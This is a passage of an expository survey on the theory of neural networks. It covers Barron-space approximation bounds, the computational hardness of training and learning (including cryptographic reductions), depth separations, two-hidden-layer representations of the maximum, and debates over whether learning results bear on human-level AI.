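The number of inputs, d, does not appear explicitly in Barron's formula, but C_f can grow with it. Barron noted this himself and wrote that C_f is, unsurprisingly, often exponentially large in d. If C_f were 2^d, then with 20 inputs and R = 1 the bound would require about 4 × 10¹⁴ neurons to reach a typical error of 0.1. C_f can be this large even when many of the function's derivatives are bounded. It typically grows exponentially for functions that depend only on the distance from the origin, although the bell curve exp(−|x|²/2) is an exception, with C_f at most √d. *On the ability of neural nets to express distributions* (2017) gives an explicit function whose constant is exponentially large however one extends the function beyond the region of interest.

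Barron also listed many functions for which C_f is modest. If the target depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs, C_f need not grow with d. For a decision tree with T nodes that tests d input bits, C_f is at most πdT. Adding, multiplying or composing such functions often keeps C_f manageable, and Barron argued that engineers and scientists commonly build functions this way.

A large C_f does not prove that a large network is necessary, because the theorem gives only an upper bound. For functions of bits, Barron bounds C_f using the sum of the Fourier amplitudes. For the majority function, which indicates whether at least half of the d bits are 1, that sum grows faster than any polynomial in d, yet a single threshold neuron can compute the function.

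### How small Barron's family is

Mao and Xu recently measured how restrictive a modest constant is. They studied a close relative of Barron's family, made up of weighted averages of ReLU neurons with a limit on the total weight. With m bits, the best possible method approximates every function of d inputs in this family to within about m^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)). For functions with r bounded derivatives, the error is about m^(−r/d). The two errors are equal when r = d/2 + 3/2, so by this measure the family for 100 inputs is about as small as the set of functions with 51 or 52 bounded derivatives.

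Mao and Xu conclude that the apparent advantages of networks come from "differences in function class complexity rather than intrinsic architectural superiority". That is a fair objection to comparing a network's rate on Barron's family with a polynomial's rate on a much larger one. It doesn't overturn Barron's comparison of networks and fixed building blocks on the same family, where only the networks come close to the limit set by the number of bits.

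Schavemaker (2025), in *Does the Barron space really defy the curse of dimensionality?*, also attributes the good rate to the target functions. By the usual rule of thumb, an error of order N^(−1/2) would require about d/2 derivatives. Barron's functions can have far fewer, but Schavemaker proves that they have another kind of smoothness, which suits networks with one hidden layer. So whether these functions avoid the curse of dimensionality depends on which kind of smoothness is used to classify them.

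Even for a function in the family, the error bound depends on how the neurons are chosen. *Barron Approximation and locally optimal weight densities for shallow neural networks* (Welper, 2026) considers targets of one variable such as |x − 1/2|^1.2, which bends most sharply near 1/2. Each ReLU neuron adds one kink to the network's graph. If we sample more kinks where the target bends more, the error falls like 1/√N, but if we spread them evenly, the sampling theorem gives no bound. Welper shows that minimising a modified training loss, the expected error of a randomly sampled network, leads to the right distribution of neurons. The simplest version of this result takes the output weights from an exact formula for the target, which a learner would not have.

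Adding layers lets networks approximate more functions with few neurons. But *Sobolev Approximation of Deep ReLU Networks in Log-Barron Space* (2026) notes that deep networks still need exponentially many weights in the worst case.

### Why the targets must be special

No method that has to store a description of its target, including networks, polynomials and lookup tables, can feasibly represent arbitrary functions of even a hundred bits. But networks of practical size classify photographs with many thousands of pixels, so the target functions in these tasks must belong to a tiny and unusually simple fraction of all possible functions.

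The bounds do not show what makes these target functions simple. One reason may be that the inputs are restricted. Photographs, for example, make up a very small part of the space of possible pixel patterns, and errors elsewhere in that space hardly matter. The targets may also contain few strong, rapid oscillations, as Barron's theorem requires, or consist of simpler functions applied in stages, which would favour deep networks. No method can approximate arbitrary targets efficiently, so any advantage that networks have over other methods must depend on which structured targets each can represent efficiently.

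## From 1988: when finding the weights is computationally intractable

A small network may be able to represent a target, but someone still has to find its weights. This is easy for a single threshold neuron, because each example puts one linear condition on the weights, as in the table for exclusive or. Linear programming, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities, finds weights that meet all the conditions, or shows that none exist, in polynomial time. With two hidden neurons, the same task is intractable in the worst case, unless a very widely held belief in computer science is wrong.

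### Fitting two hidden neurons

Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), noted that training ran very slowly in practice and asked whether better algorithms might exist. Their network has n input bits, two hidden threshold neurons and one threshold output neuron. They proved that deciding whether any weights make the network reproduce a given list of examples is NP-complete.

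A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method for any of the thousands of known NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The proof turns a known NP-complete problem, set splitting, into a list of examples. Suppose we have some people and a list of committees, and want to divide the people into two groups so that no committee lies wholly inside one group. Give each person an input bit. With three people and the committees {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the examples are:

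| Inputs | Stand for | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | nobody | 1 |
| 100, 010, 001 | each person alone | 0 |
| 110, 011 | the two committees | 1 |

Suppose the output neuron gives 1 only when both hidden neurons do. Each person's input must then switch off at least one hidden neuron, and we put the person in that neuron's group. Neither neuron can switch off for both 100 and 010. If one did, its weights and bias would satisfy w₁ + b < 0 and w₂ + b < 0, with b ≥ 0 because it must stay on for 000. Adding the first two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + b < −b ≤ 0, so the neuron would also switch off for 110, where the correct output is 1. Persons 1 and 2 therefore belong in different groups, as do persons 2 and 3.

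The split {1, 3} and {2} works here, and it gives us the weights. The first neuron checks whether −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ + ½ ≥ 0, and the second whether 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ + ½ ≥ 0. If we add the committee {1, 3}, no split exists, and no weights fit. Blum and Rivest added three more inputs and six more examples to rule out other settings of the output neuron. We could therefore use any fast algorithm for fitting this network to split sets quickly.

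The theorem concerns worst-case lists of examples, and it applies only to a learner that must use this particular network. Blum and Rivest pointed out that another network, or another encoding of the inputs, might make training easy. For example, if the output neuron computes exclusive or, and inputs can take three values, fitting the network is again NP-complete. But the network's output depends only on whether two weighted sums have the same sign, or equivalently on the sign of their product. Multiplying out the product gives a weighted sum of the inputs and of products of pairs of inputs. A single threshold neuron that receives those pairwise products as extra inputs can therefore fit everything the original network can, and linear programming finds its weights. For 100 original inputs, the neuron needs about 5,000 extra ones.

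### Training a larger network than necessary

Theorists call learning "proper" if the learner must return a network of the prescribed shape, and "improper" if it may return anything that predicts well. Practitioners need only improper learning. Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, showed how much easier fitting becomes when the network is very large.

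Suppose there are 1,000 examples and the last hidden layer has at least 1,000 neurons. If all the incoming weights are drawn at random and then fixed, that layer turns each example into a list of at least 1,000 numbers, and these lists will almost certainly be linearly independent. Finding output weights that fit every example then means solving 1,000 linear equations in at least 1,000 unknowns, which takes a computer well under a second.

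Livni and colleagues warned that networks this large would overfit in any reasonable scenario. That was too pessimistic, since networks with more weights than examples often predict well on new data, but their argument does concern only how well the network fits the sample.

They also tried a milder version. They generated data from a random network with 150 inputs and 60 hidden ReLU neurons, then trained new networks with 60, 120, 240 and 480 hidden neurons on it. Although 60 hidden neurons were enough to represent the target exactly, SGD converged much faster on the larger networks. However, the target was random rather than designed to be difficult.

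If extra neurons always helped this much, an algorithm could efficiently learn all networks of polynomial size, and could therefore learn, from examples alone, any rule that a fast program computes. Livni and colleagues recall that a threshold network with on the order of T² neurons can compute any function that a program computes in T steps, and that the number of examples needed to determine the function grows only polynomially with T.

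### How an efficient learner would break ciphers

Cryptographers design fast programs, called pseudorandom functions, whose rule nobody can recover from examples. Each has a secret key, say 128 random bits, and without the key no polynomial-time test can distinguish the program's outputs from coin flips. Since the program is fast, a network of moderate size can compute it, with the key stored in the weights.

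Suppose that someone has an efficient learner for all networks of that size. We can use it to test an unknown box that contains either a pseudorandom function or a long table of real coin flips:

1. Feed random inputs to the box and record its outputs.
2. Train the learner on some of these examples.
3. Score its predictions on the others.

If the box contains coin flips, the predictions will be right about half the time, because past flips carry no information about new ones. If it contains the pseudorandom function, some small network matches the data perfectly, so the learner's guarantee applies and its predictions will be right, say, 99% of the time. We could therefore tell what is in the box by checking the learner's accuracy, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function. So no such learner can exist if pseudorandom functions exist.

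The argument allows the learner to return any program that runs in polynomial time, whether that is a network a thousand times larger than necessary or something other than a network. The obstacle is computation, not a shortage of data. Each example rules out about half of the remaining keys, so 200 examples almost certainly leave only the right one. But trying all 2¹²⁸ keys at a billion a second would take about 10²² years.

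Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant published an argument of this kind in 1989, using public-key ciphers. Anyone can encrypt with a public key, so an attacker can encrypt a million random bits to get a million training examples, each a ciphertext paired with its bit. The learner's target is the decryption function, which a small threshold network with a fixed number of layers can compute. A learner that succeeded on these examples could decrypt other people's messages.

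In 2006 Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov reduced the target to a single hidden layer. Each hidden neuron outputs 1 only if the input is on a particular side of a flat boundary, and the network outputs 1 only if every hidden neuron does. If a certain public-key cipher is secure, no efficient algorithm can learn all such targets, even when the number of hidden neurons grows much more slowly than the number of inputs.

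Livni and colleagues showed that changing the activation function does not help. Two ReLU neurons can replace each threshold neuron, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) is 0 when z is at most 0 and 1 when z is at least 1. Limiting the size of the weights helps in theory. If the absolute values of each sigmoid neuron's incoming weights and constant add up to at most L, a network with one hidden layer is learnable in time polynomial in d^(4L ln(11L² + 1)), where d is the number of inputs. This expression is about d⁵⁵ when L = 3.

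### Gaussian inputs and exact outputs

The hardness might come from the ciphertexts, which are unusual inputs, and not from the networks. To test this, theorists study inputs whose coordinates are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that learning is still hard on these inputs if the "learning with rounding" assumption from cryptography holds. Their targets are ReLU networks with two hidden layers and weights of polynomial size, and the examples contain no errors. Under the assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can reach a certain small error on all of these targets. Roughly, the assumption is that weighted sums with secret weights look random after each sum is divided by a fixed number and its remainder is rounded.

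*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) gives a similar result for one hidden layer, under a related assumption, when the outputs contain a small amount of Gaussian noise. Earlier proofs for one hidden layer required noise chosen to mislead the learner.

All these results depend on unproved assumptions, but an efficient learner would disprove assumptions that cryptographers rely on for real ciphers. The results also concern worst-case hardness, meaning that every efficient algorithm fails on some targets in the class. Those may be targets that nobody outside cryptography would want to learn.

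### Sums of ReLUs with positive weights

Since no efficient algorithm can learn every small network, theorists look for restricted classes that one can. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time*, settled a long-standing case in October. Their targets have the form

f(x) = β₁ ReLU(w₁·x) + … + βₖ ReLU(wₖ·x), with every βᵢ ≥ 0

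The neurons have no bias terms, the d inputs are Gaussian, and each example gives f(x) exactly, though the method also tolerates independent noise. The directions wᵢ can be anything, even nearly parallel, a case many earlier methods could not handle. For any ε, the algorithm uses time and examples polynomial in d, k and 1/ε. With probability at least 2/3, its root-mean-square error is at most ε times the root-mean-square size of f.

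The first algorithm for this problem that needed no assumptions about the directions appeared in 2020. It took a number of steps polynomial in d/ε, plus (k/ε)^(O(k²)). Ignoring constants, the second term is 10²⁰⁰ steps for ten neurons and a 10% error. Later algorithms were faster, but none took a number of steps polynomial in both k and 1/ε.

The new algorithm starts from the identity ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The z/2 terms add up to a linear function, which is easy to estimate and subtract, leaving a sum of the terms βᵢ|wᵢ·x|/2. Averaging the output multiplied by suitable polynomials of x then gives a matrix in which each hidden direction wᵢ has the weight βᵢ|wᵢ·u|^(2p), where u is a random probe direction. Suppose |w·u| is 0.2 for one hidden direction and 0.1 for another with the same β. With p = 5, the first direction gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the second, so it dominates the matrix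 and the algorithm can estimate it.

Many random probes produce a long list of candidate directions. The algorithm moves them closer to the hidden directions, tests them against the data, discards bad ones and duplicates, and repeats. Each round shrinks the remaining angles between the candidates and the hidden directions by a constant factor. A final convex fit finds the coefficients. The result is a linear function plus at most 2k ReLUs, so this is improper learning, but the learned network is not much larger than the target.

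Restricting the weights to be positive leaves a class of functions that is far from universal. A sum of ReLUs with positive weights is convex, and without added constants it also satisfies f(2x) = 2f(x). The class excludes even the two-neuron network for exclusive or, which has a negative output weight and an added constant. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that their method uses only averages of the output multiplied by functions of the input, and earlier lower bounds show that no efficient method of that type can handle weights of mixed sign. No one yet knows whether some other efficient method can do so for exact data and neurons without added constants. The algorithm was also designed specifically for this problem, so its success does not prove that ordinary training would find these targets.

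### Universal approximation as an argument for human-level AI

Two opposing arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the general intelligence of a human, rely on theorems of these kinds. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend their view that AGI is mathematically impossible. They describe unnamed opponents who appeal to universal approximation, arguing that if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network can represent it.

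This inference is a sound reply to the claim that no network could compute what a person does, just as no perceptron can compute exclusive or. Sutherland's example of a very smart human's replies showed that some network can do it for texts of limited length. But that network may be impossibly large, and the argument gives no way to find it.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem does not show that training on finite data will find the weights. They add that it covers only fixed functions on bounded domains, whereas living things face open and shifting ones, and that it assumes the target exists as a stable mapping.

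They are right about training, and the hardness results support a stronger claim than theirs, since some targets have small networks that no efficient procedure finds. The other two restrictions matter less for representation. Any real device receives inputs of bounded size, and a change in which inputs are common need not change the correct response to each. If a person's response depends on earlier events, we can include those events in the input. The remaining worry is about data, because past behaviour may be a poor sample of future behaviour.

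Landgrebe and Smith express this worry in terms of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average along one long history equals the average over all possible histories. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round, but the typical player loses about 5%. After 100 rounds, the average is about 130 times the original stake, while the typical player has about half a percent of it left. They argue that the data people generate similarly come from a process whose future differs from its past, so a low error on past data doesn't guarantee a low error on future data.

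The gamble is easy to learn, though, because the rule that generates wealth is stable even though wealth is non-ergodic. Anyone who watches one player for a few dozen rounds can see that the multiplier is always 1.5 or 0.6, about equally often, and can work out both averages. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example does not carry over to real complex systems, where they believe there is no such regularity to find. Their conclusion depends on that belief, but their formal argument doesn't establish it. The argument shows that a guarantee is missing, not that learning will fail. By their own account, human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any such guarantee.

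Landgrebe and Smith also make the testable prediction that machines will fail on data that developers hold out from training and continually renew, because, they argue, machines cannot cope with sequences that were absent from their training material. They have good reasons to distrust public benchmarks. When OpenAI audited 138 problems from the coding test SWE-bench Verified, it found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and several developers' models could reproduce some reference solutions from memory. But Landgrebe and Smith also report that leading models solved roughly 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which uses code that is not public. That is far below the scores above 70% on the older test, partly because the tasks are harder, but it is too high to support the claim that machines cannot cope with such material.

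Less than seven weeks after the date on the paper that made this prediction, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), calls the two big open problems in optimisation. Nobody had found these solutions before, so no training set contained them. The prediction is therefore false as stated, though this does not prove that AGI is possible.

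### Intractability as an argument against it

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, use complexity theory to argue that nobody can feasibly create human-like cognition by learning from data. They imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution of situations paired with human behaviour. She must find a program, below a given length, that picks an appropriate behaviour in new situations slightly more often than random choice would. They call this problem AI-by-Learning and prove it intractable.

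The proof resembles the test with the unknown box. It starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, where the task is to decide which of two cases holds: either some small program predicts every output correctly, or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. Computer scientists already knew that this problem is intractable. A method for AI-by-Learning would solve it, because the method would find a program that beats chance in the first case but not in the second.

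The argument's strengths are that it covers every learning method, including ones nobody has invented, and that its standard of success is far below human level. If Dr Ingenia cannot meet that standard even with perfect access to data, real engineers with messy data would seem unable to meet it either.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the informal argument is about the distribution of human behaviour, while the proof allows any distribution that a fast program can sample from. The theorem therefore shows that every learning method fails on some distribution, but not whether human behaviour is one of those distributions.

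To show the gap, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same proof would then show that classifying ImageNet images is intractable, yet networks have done it well since 2012. It would also show that learning whether an image is brighter than average grey is intractable.

Guerzhoy compares this to calling a particular logic puzzle hard without looking at its structure. Deciding whether a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables has a solution is NP-complete in general, but a fast method exists when each condition involves only two variables. Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they gave Dr Ingenia ideal conditions. But they also made her task harder by requiring a method that works on every distribution.

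Guerzhoy considers the argument that human behaviour contains the hard cases because people can carry out algorithms, including encryption, and finds it incomplete. People do long calculations on paper, and a learner that also sees the intermediate steps may have a much easier problem. If the data leave out a secret key, no learner can predict the ciphertext, but neither can a human onlooker, so failing at this would hardly make a machine less human-like.

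Guerzhoy's objection succeeds. Van Rooij and colleagues prove something close to what the cryptographic argument already implied, that no efficient method learns every rule a fast program can compute. The performance of language models in late 2026 is also evidence against their conclusion, since the models choose suitable replies in new conversations far more often than chance. Success at one problem size cannot refute a theorem about how computing time grows with problem size, but it suggests that human behaviour is not among the distributions on which learning fails. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-level AI is learnable, but argues that a valid proof of the opposite would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

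## From 2015: what depth saves, and whether training can use it

One hidden layer is enough for universal approximation, yet engineers build networks with dozens of layers. One possible reason is that some targets take far fewer neurons when a network can work through them in stages. Matus Telgarsky published the standard example in 2015. It starts from the tent function, which needs two ReLU neurons:

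T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

As x goes from 0 to 1, T rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. If a second copy of T takes the first copy's output as its input, that input goes from 0 to 1 and back, so the graph of the second copy's output against x has two tents. Each further copy doubles the number of tents. A network with k hidden layers of two neurons each can therefore compute a sawtooth with 2ᵏ straight pieces.

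Extra width adds pieces much more slowly than extra depth. In a single hidden layer, each ReLU adds at most one kink, so N neurons give at most N + 1 pieces. For k = 20, the deep network has 40 neurons, while a network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,048,575. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove a general bound in *Expressivity Saturation*. Along any straight line through the input space, the number of pieces is at most the product of (width + 1) over all hidden layers. By that bound, two equal hidden layers need at least 2,046 neurons in total and three need at least 303, so most of the possible saving comes with the second layer.

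Settling for an approximation hardly helps the shallow network, for the same reason that a hundred threshold neurons could not follow a thousand waves.

Nobody wants to learn a sawtooth with slopes of a million, but it is useful as a component. Dmitry Yarotsky used it to approximate x² on the interval from 0 to 1. Write Tⱼ for j copies of the tent, each feeding the next:

x² ≈ x − T₁(x)/4 − T₂(x)/16 − … − Tₘ(x)/4ᵐ

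With m = 9, the error is below one millionth, and 27 neurons in nine hidden layers are enough. A single hidden layer needs about 360 neurons for the same accuracy. A network that can square can also multiply, using the identity for xy given earlier, so it can compute polynomials.

### Distances, and functions built in stages

Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir showed in 2016 that a single extra layer can save exponentially many neurons. Their target function is radial, meaning it depends only on the input's distance from the origin, and it switches value across many thin shells. A network with two hidden layers can approximate it with modest width. The first layer approximates each xᵢ², and the second takes the sum of these squares and applies a function of one variable to it. With one hidden layer, the error stays above a fixed constant unless the width grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

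This is because each neuron's output in a single hidden layer varies in only one direction. A radial function contains waves in every direction equally, and a high-dimensional space has exponentially many directions that differ substantially.

The result also depends on how the inputs are distributed. Eldan and Shamir drew them from a distribution in which very distant points are fairly common. Safran (2026) points out in *Every Layer Counts* that when the inputs are spread evenly over a cube, one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate any target of bounded slope to any fixed accuracy.

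Tomaso Poggio, who had called Kolmogorov's theorem irrelevant in 1989, proposed with colleagues in 2017 that depth helps because many real targets are compositional. For example, a function of eight inputs that combines them in pairs, then combines the four results in pairs, then the last two, consists of seven functions of two variables each. For an error of 0.1 and one bounded derivative, the formula e^(−d/r) gives on the order of 10² weights for each part, or 700 in all, against 10⁸ for an arbitrary function of eight inputs. A deep network can therefore escape the curse of dimensionality if its layers match the way the target is built. The comparison doesn't prove that shallow networks need 10⁸ weights for compositional targets, because that figure covers all smooth functions, most of which are not compositional.

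Boolean circuits are an extreme case of composition. If a and b are bits, ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, so it equals the product ab. Each of the 16 possible gates on two bits is a constant plus multiples of a, b and ab. Exclusive or, for example, is a + b − 2ab. Each gate therefore needs only one ReLU neuron, and other neurons can carry earlier bits forward because ReLU(a) = a for a bit. A circuit with n inputs and s gates, whose longest chain has D gates, becomes a network with D hidden layers and at most n + 2s neurons in each. The adder for two 64-bit numbers has about 320 gates, so it needs at most 768 neurons per layer.

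So every function with a small circuit has a small deep network. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) call deep networks "the ultimate choice of hypothesis class" for expressive power, and use the rest of *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* to explain why expressive power is not enough.

### Why fixed depths were hard to separate

Telgarsky compared a fixed depth with one that grows, and Eldan and Shamir compared one hidden layer with two. For the next ten years, nobody could prove an exponential gap between two hidden layers and any larger fixed number. Computer scientists had already proved a gap at every depth for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates in the 1980s, according to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026).

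Neural networks closely resemble threshold circuits, in which the inputs are bits and every neuron, including the output neuron, is a threshold. Gal Vardi and Shamir showed that, for well-behaved targets and inputs, proving an exponential gap between networks with three hidden ReLU layers and networks with some larger fixed number would settle a long-standing open problem about those circuits.

For networks with five or more hidden layers, a proof would also have to get past a barrier that Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich discovered. Most known ways of proving that small circuits cannot compute some function would also give a fast test for telling random functions from functions that small circuits can compute. But small threshold circuits can probably compute pseudorandom functions, which no fast test can tell from random ones.

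Safran got around this in August 2026. For every fixed number L of hidden layers, there is a target function of d inputs that a network with L + 1 hidden layers can compute exactly with a width of order d⁴. A network with L hidden layers has a mean squared error of at least 1/24 unless its width exceeds 2ᵈ/(2dL), which is about 2 × 10²⁷ neurons for d = 100 and L = 3.

However, all the inputs lie exponentially far from the origin. Shrinking them to an ordinary range makes the target exponentially steep, like the sawtooth. Vardi and Shamir's result doesn't cover such cases, which is why the proof could succeed. We don't yet know whether there are exponential gaps between all fixed depths for moderately steep targets on ordinary inputs.

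### The maximum of n numbers

Depth would also matter in a stronger sense if networks with few layers, however wide, could not compute some functions exactly. A ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise-linear function. Every such function of n inputs can be written by adding and subtracting maxima of n + 1 linear expressions, so the question becomes how many layers a network needs to compute the maximum of n numbers.

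Since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), a ReLU network can find the maximum of n numbers by comparing them in pairs, then comparing the larger ones in pairs, and so on. This takes log₂ n hidden layers, rounded up. One hidden layer is not enough even for three numbers, because each neuron's output bends along an entire plane, while the maximum bends along the plane x₁ = x₂ only where x₃ is smaller. In 2021 Christoph Hertrich and colleagues conjectured that the pairwise method uses the fewest hidden layers possible, which would mean five numbers need three.

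Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, refuted this with an explicit formula. A second hidden layer can compare sums of pairwise maxima, and the output neuron can subtract some results from others. Nine such terms are enough:

max(x₁, …, x₅) = ½ (P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + Q − R₁₃ − R₁₄ − R₂₃ − R₂₄)

For example, P₁ is the larger of max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂) and max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₁, x₄). For the inputs 7, 3, 5, 2 and 4, the five positive terms are 14, 10, 12, 10 and 10, and the four negative ones are 12, 10, 10 and 10. Half the difference between their sums is 7, the largest input. Whenever one of the first four numbers is the largest, its P term is twice that number and the other eight terms cancel.

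In *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (July 2026), Rueß and colleagues used a computer to find two-hidden-layer networks that compute the maximum of n numbers for every n from 3 to 12. They averaged candidate terms over all orderings of the inputs, so they had to check only inputs in increasing order. For those inputs, requiring the network to equal the maximum gives a finite system of linear equations, which they solved in exact fractions. Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, independently found different networks for five to eight numbers. Rueß and colleagues conjectured that two hidden layers always suffice, but thought that proving even a depth bound that grows more slowly than log n was probably "out of reach with current techniques".

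Three months later, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) proved the full conjecture in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, showing that two hidden layers can exactly reproduce any ReLU network, however deep. They translate functions into shapes. The maximum of n numbers corresponds to a simplex, the shape with n corners that generalises the triangle and the tetrahedron. One hidden layer can make parallelograms and their higher-dimensional relatives, and a second can join one of these to a point to form a pyramid. Cutting a shape into pieces requires no extra layers, because a formula rebuilds the whole by adding and subtracting the pieces and their overlaps. The proof assembles the simplex from pyramids and lower-dimensional leftovers, and handles the leftovers with the same construction for fewer numbers.

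The weights have to be suitable fractions. With integer weights, the old conjecture is true and the tournament is optimal.

### The width of a two-layer maximum

The two-layer networks can be enormous. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives an explicit construction for the maximum, found with AI coding tools and checked in the proof checker Lean. For ten numbers, it uses 56 neurons in the first hidden layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second. A tournament computes the same maximum with 31 neurons in four hidden layers.

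Much of that trillion may be unnecessary. For six numbers, the formula gives 315,872 neurons in the second layer, but Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, gives a network with hidden layers of only 17 and 41 neurons.

Some extra width is unavoidable, though. *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (Safran, January 2026) proved that a network with two hidden layers needs a width of about d²/8 to find the maximum of d numbers. For 1,000 numbers, that is about 125,000 neurons, compared with about 1,500 in the widest layer of a tournament.

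The proof uses a graph with one point per input. After a step that removes the added constants and may double the number of neurons, each first-layer neuron accounts for the tie between at most one pair of inputs. If the layer is too narrow, some three inputs have none of their ties accounted for. When all the other inputs are very negative, the first layer acts on those three as a linear map. The one remaining hidden layer would have to compute the maximum of three numbers, which is impossible.

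A huge gap remains between this quadratic lower bound for the maximum and Zimmermann's construction. Safran's August paper proves an exponential lower bound for another piecewise-linear function, which three hidden layers of polynomial width can compute. Two hidden layers can compute every function that more can, but they need exponentially many neurons in the first layer to match this one even on the unit cube.

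### How many pieces trained networks use

Boris Hanin and David Rolnick reported in 2019 that, for ordinary random starting weights, the average number of linear pieces along a line grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. Exponentially many pieces require very special weights, which suggests that networks don't succeed by making that many.

Qi and colleagues counted pieces exactly, both before and after training. In one experiment, they trained networks with three hidden layers of equal width to reproduce piecewise-linear functions of one variable. They considered a network size successful if all three runs ended with an error of at most 0.02 everywhere.

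| Pieces in the target | Fewest neurons the counting rule allows | Smallest size that trained successfully |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 108 |
| 8 | 3 | 150 |
| 12 | 4 | 138 |
| 16 | 5 | 144 |
| 24 | 6 | none up to 192 |
| 32 | 7 | none up to 192 |

The middle column gives only a necessary condition, so part of the difference may reflect a real need for capacity rather than a failure of training. But a single hidden layer of 32 ReLUs can represent any continuous target with 32 pieces, and a network with three hidden layers of 64 can easily do the same. Training therefore failed in the last two rows even though the networks had more than enough capacity.

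Qi and colleagues also trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons on random points in a square with random yes-or-no labels. It began with about 1,150 linear regions. With 500 points, the number rose to more than 4,000. With 10,000 points, it fell to about 40, and the network no longer separated the classes usefully. They call this "expressivity saturation". But the result depends a good deal on the optimiser. In a run with 5,000 points, Adam left about 450 regions, while SGD left 962, a much smaller drop. Random labels are also a poor model of a hard but learnable task, since there is no rule to find.

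### What the gradient can see of a sawtooth

The sawtooth gives a more direct example of depth failing to help. A function that is 1 where the sawtooth is above ½ and −1 where it is below has about 2ᵏ thin stripes. Malach and colleagues proved that gradient descent cannot learn this function in a polynomial number of steps, even with a deep network that can represent it perfectly.

With the loss they use, each component of the gradient at the start of training is, up to sign, the target times the network's sensitivity to one weight, averaged over all inputs. That sensitivity initially changes smoothly with the input, so it is almost the same on neighbouring stripes. The target has opposite signs on those stripes, so their contributions nearly cancel. If the sensitivity were x², for example, the average would have magnitude 2^−(2k+2), about 2 × 10⁻¹³ for k = 20 and 2 × 10⁻⁶¹ for k = 100. The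 weights hardly move, so the next gradient is just as small. Scaling the gradient up would not help in practice, because a computer's rounding errors are much larger than a gradient this small.

Their general theorem replaces the stripes with any target that networks with two hidden layers cannot approximate even weakly. A weak approximation is one that beats the constant answer 0 by a margin that shrinks no faster than 1 over a polynomial. On such a target, gradient descent makes almost no progress, whatever the depth of the network being trained. The proof uses the fact that networks with two hidden layers can approximate any smooth function of the input, including each weight's sensitivity. A target uncorrelated with all those shallow networks is therefore nearly uncorrelated with every sensitivity, and the gradient contains almost no information about it.

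The theorem has substantial limits. It assumes smooth activation functions and exact gradients over the whole distribution. It treats the number of inputs as fixed, and the shallow networks it considers can be exponentially wide in that number. Malach and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the target's exponential steepness. They also explain that the proof doesn't extend to SGD on single examples, because Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon had shown that this form of SGD can imitate any polynomial-time learning algorithm with a suitably designed network.

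A second theorem concerns statistical query learners, which receive only approximate averages over the data. They can weakly learn a family of targets if and only if a polynomial number of basis functions, fixed in advance, can weakly approximate every member. The family of parity functions does not meet this condition, even though small networks can represent them.

A shallow network satisfies the condition in both theorems if it captures even a small part of the target, and a trained deep network may then capture much more. The theorems therefore don't imply that deep networks learn only what shallow ones can represent well. Eldan and Shamir's radial functions seem to meet the condition, so the theorems don't settle whether deep networks can learn them.

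### Targets for which training does use depth

Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, studied a simpler radial target that equals 1 inside a ball around the origin and 0 outside. Their network has one hidden layer of S-shaped neurons with fixed random weights. Gradient descent adjusts only the output weights, and a final step clips the result to between 0 and 1. They proved that this method reaches any desired accuracy with polynomial width, data and time.

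Without the clipping step, the same kind of network cannot get its mean squared error below about 1/d⁴ on one distribution of inputs unless its width is exponential. On another distribution, ordinary gradient descent leaves the error above 1/400 unless it runs for exponential time. Clipping helps because the random neurons can together form a function that is above 1 inside the ball and below 0 outside it, except near the boundary, and clipping then sets those values to 1 and 0.

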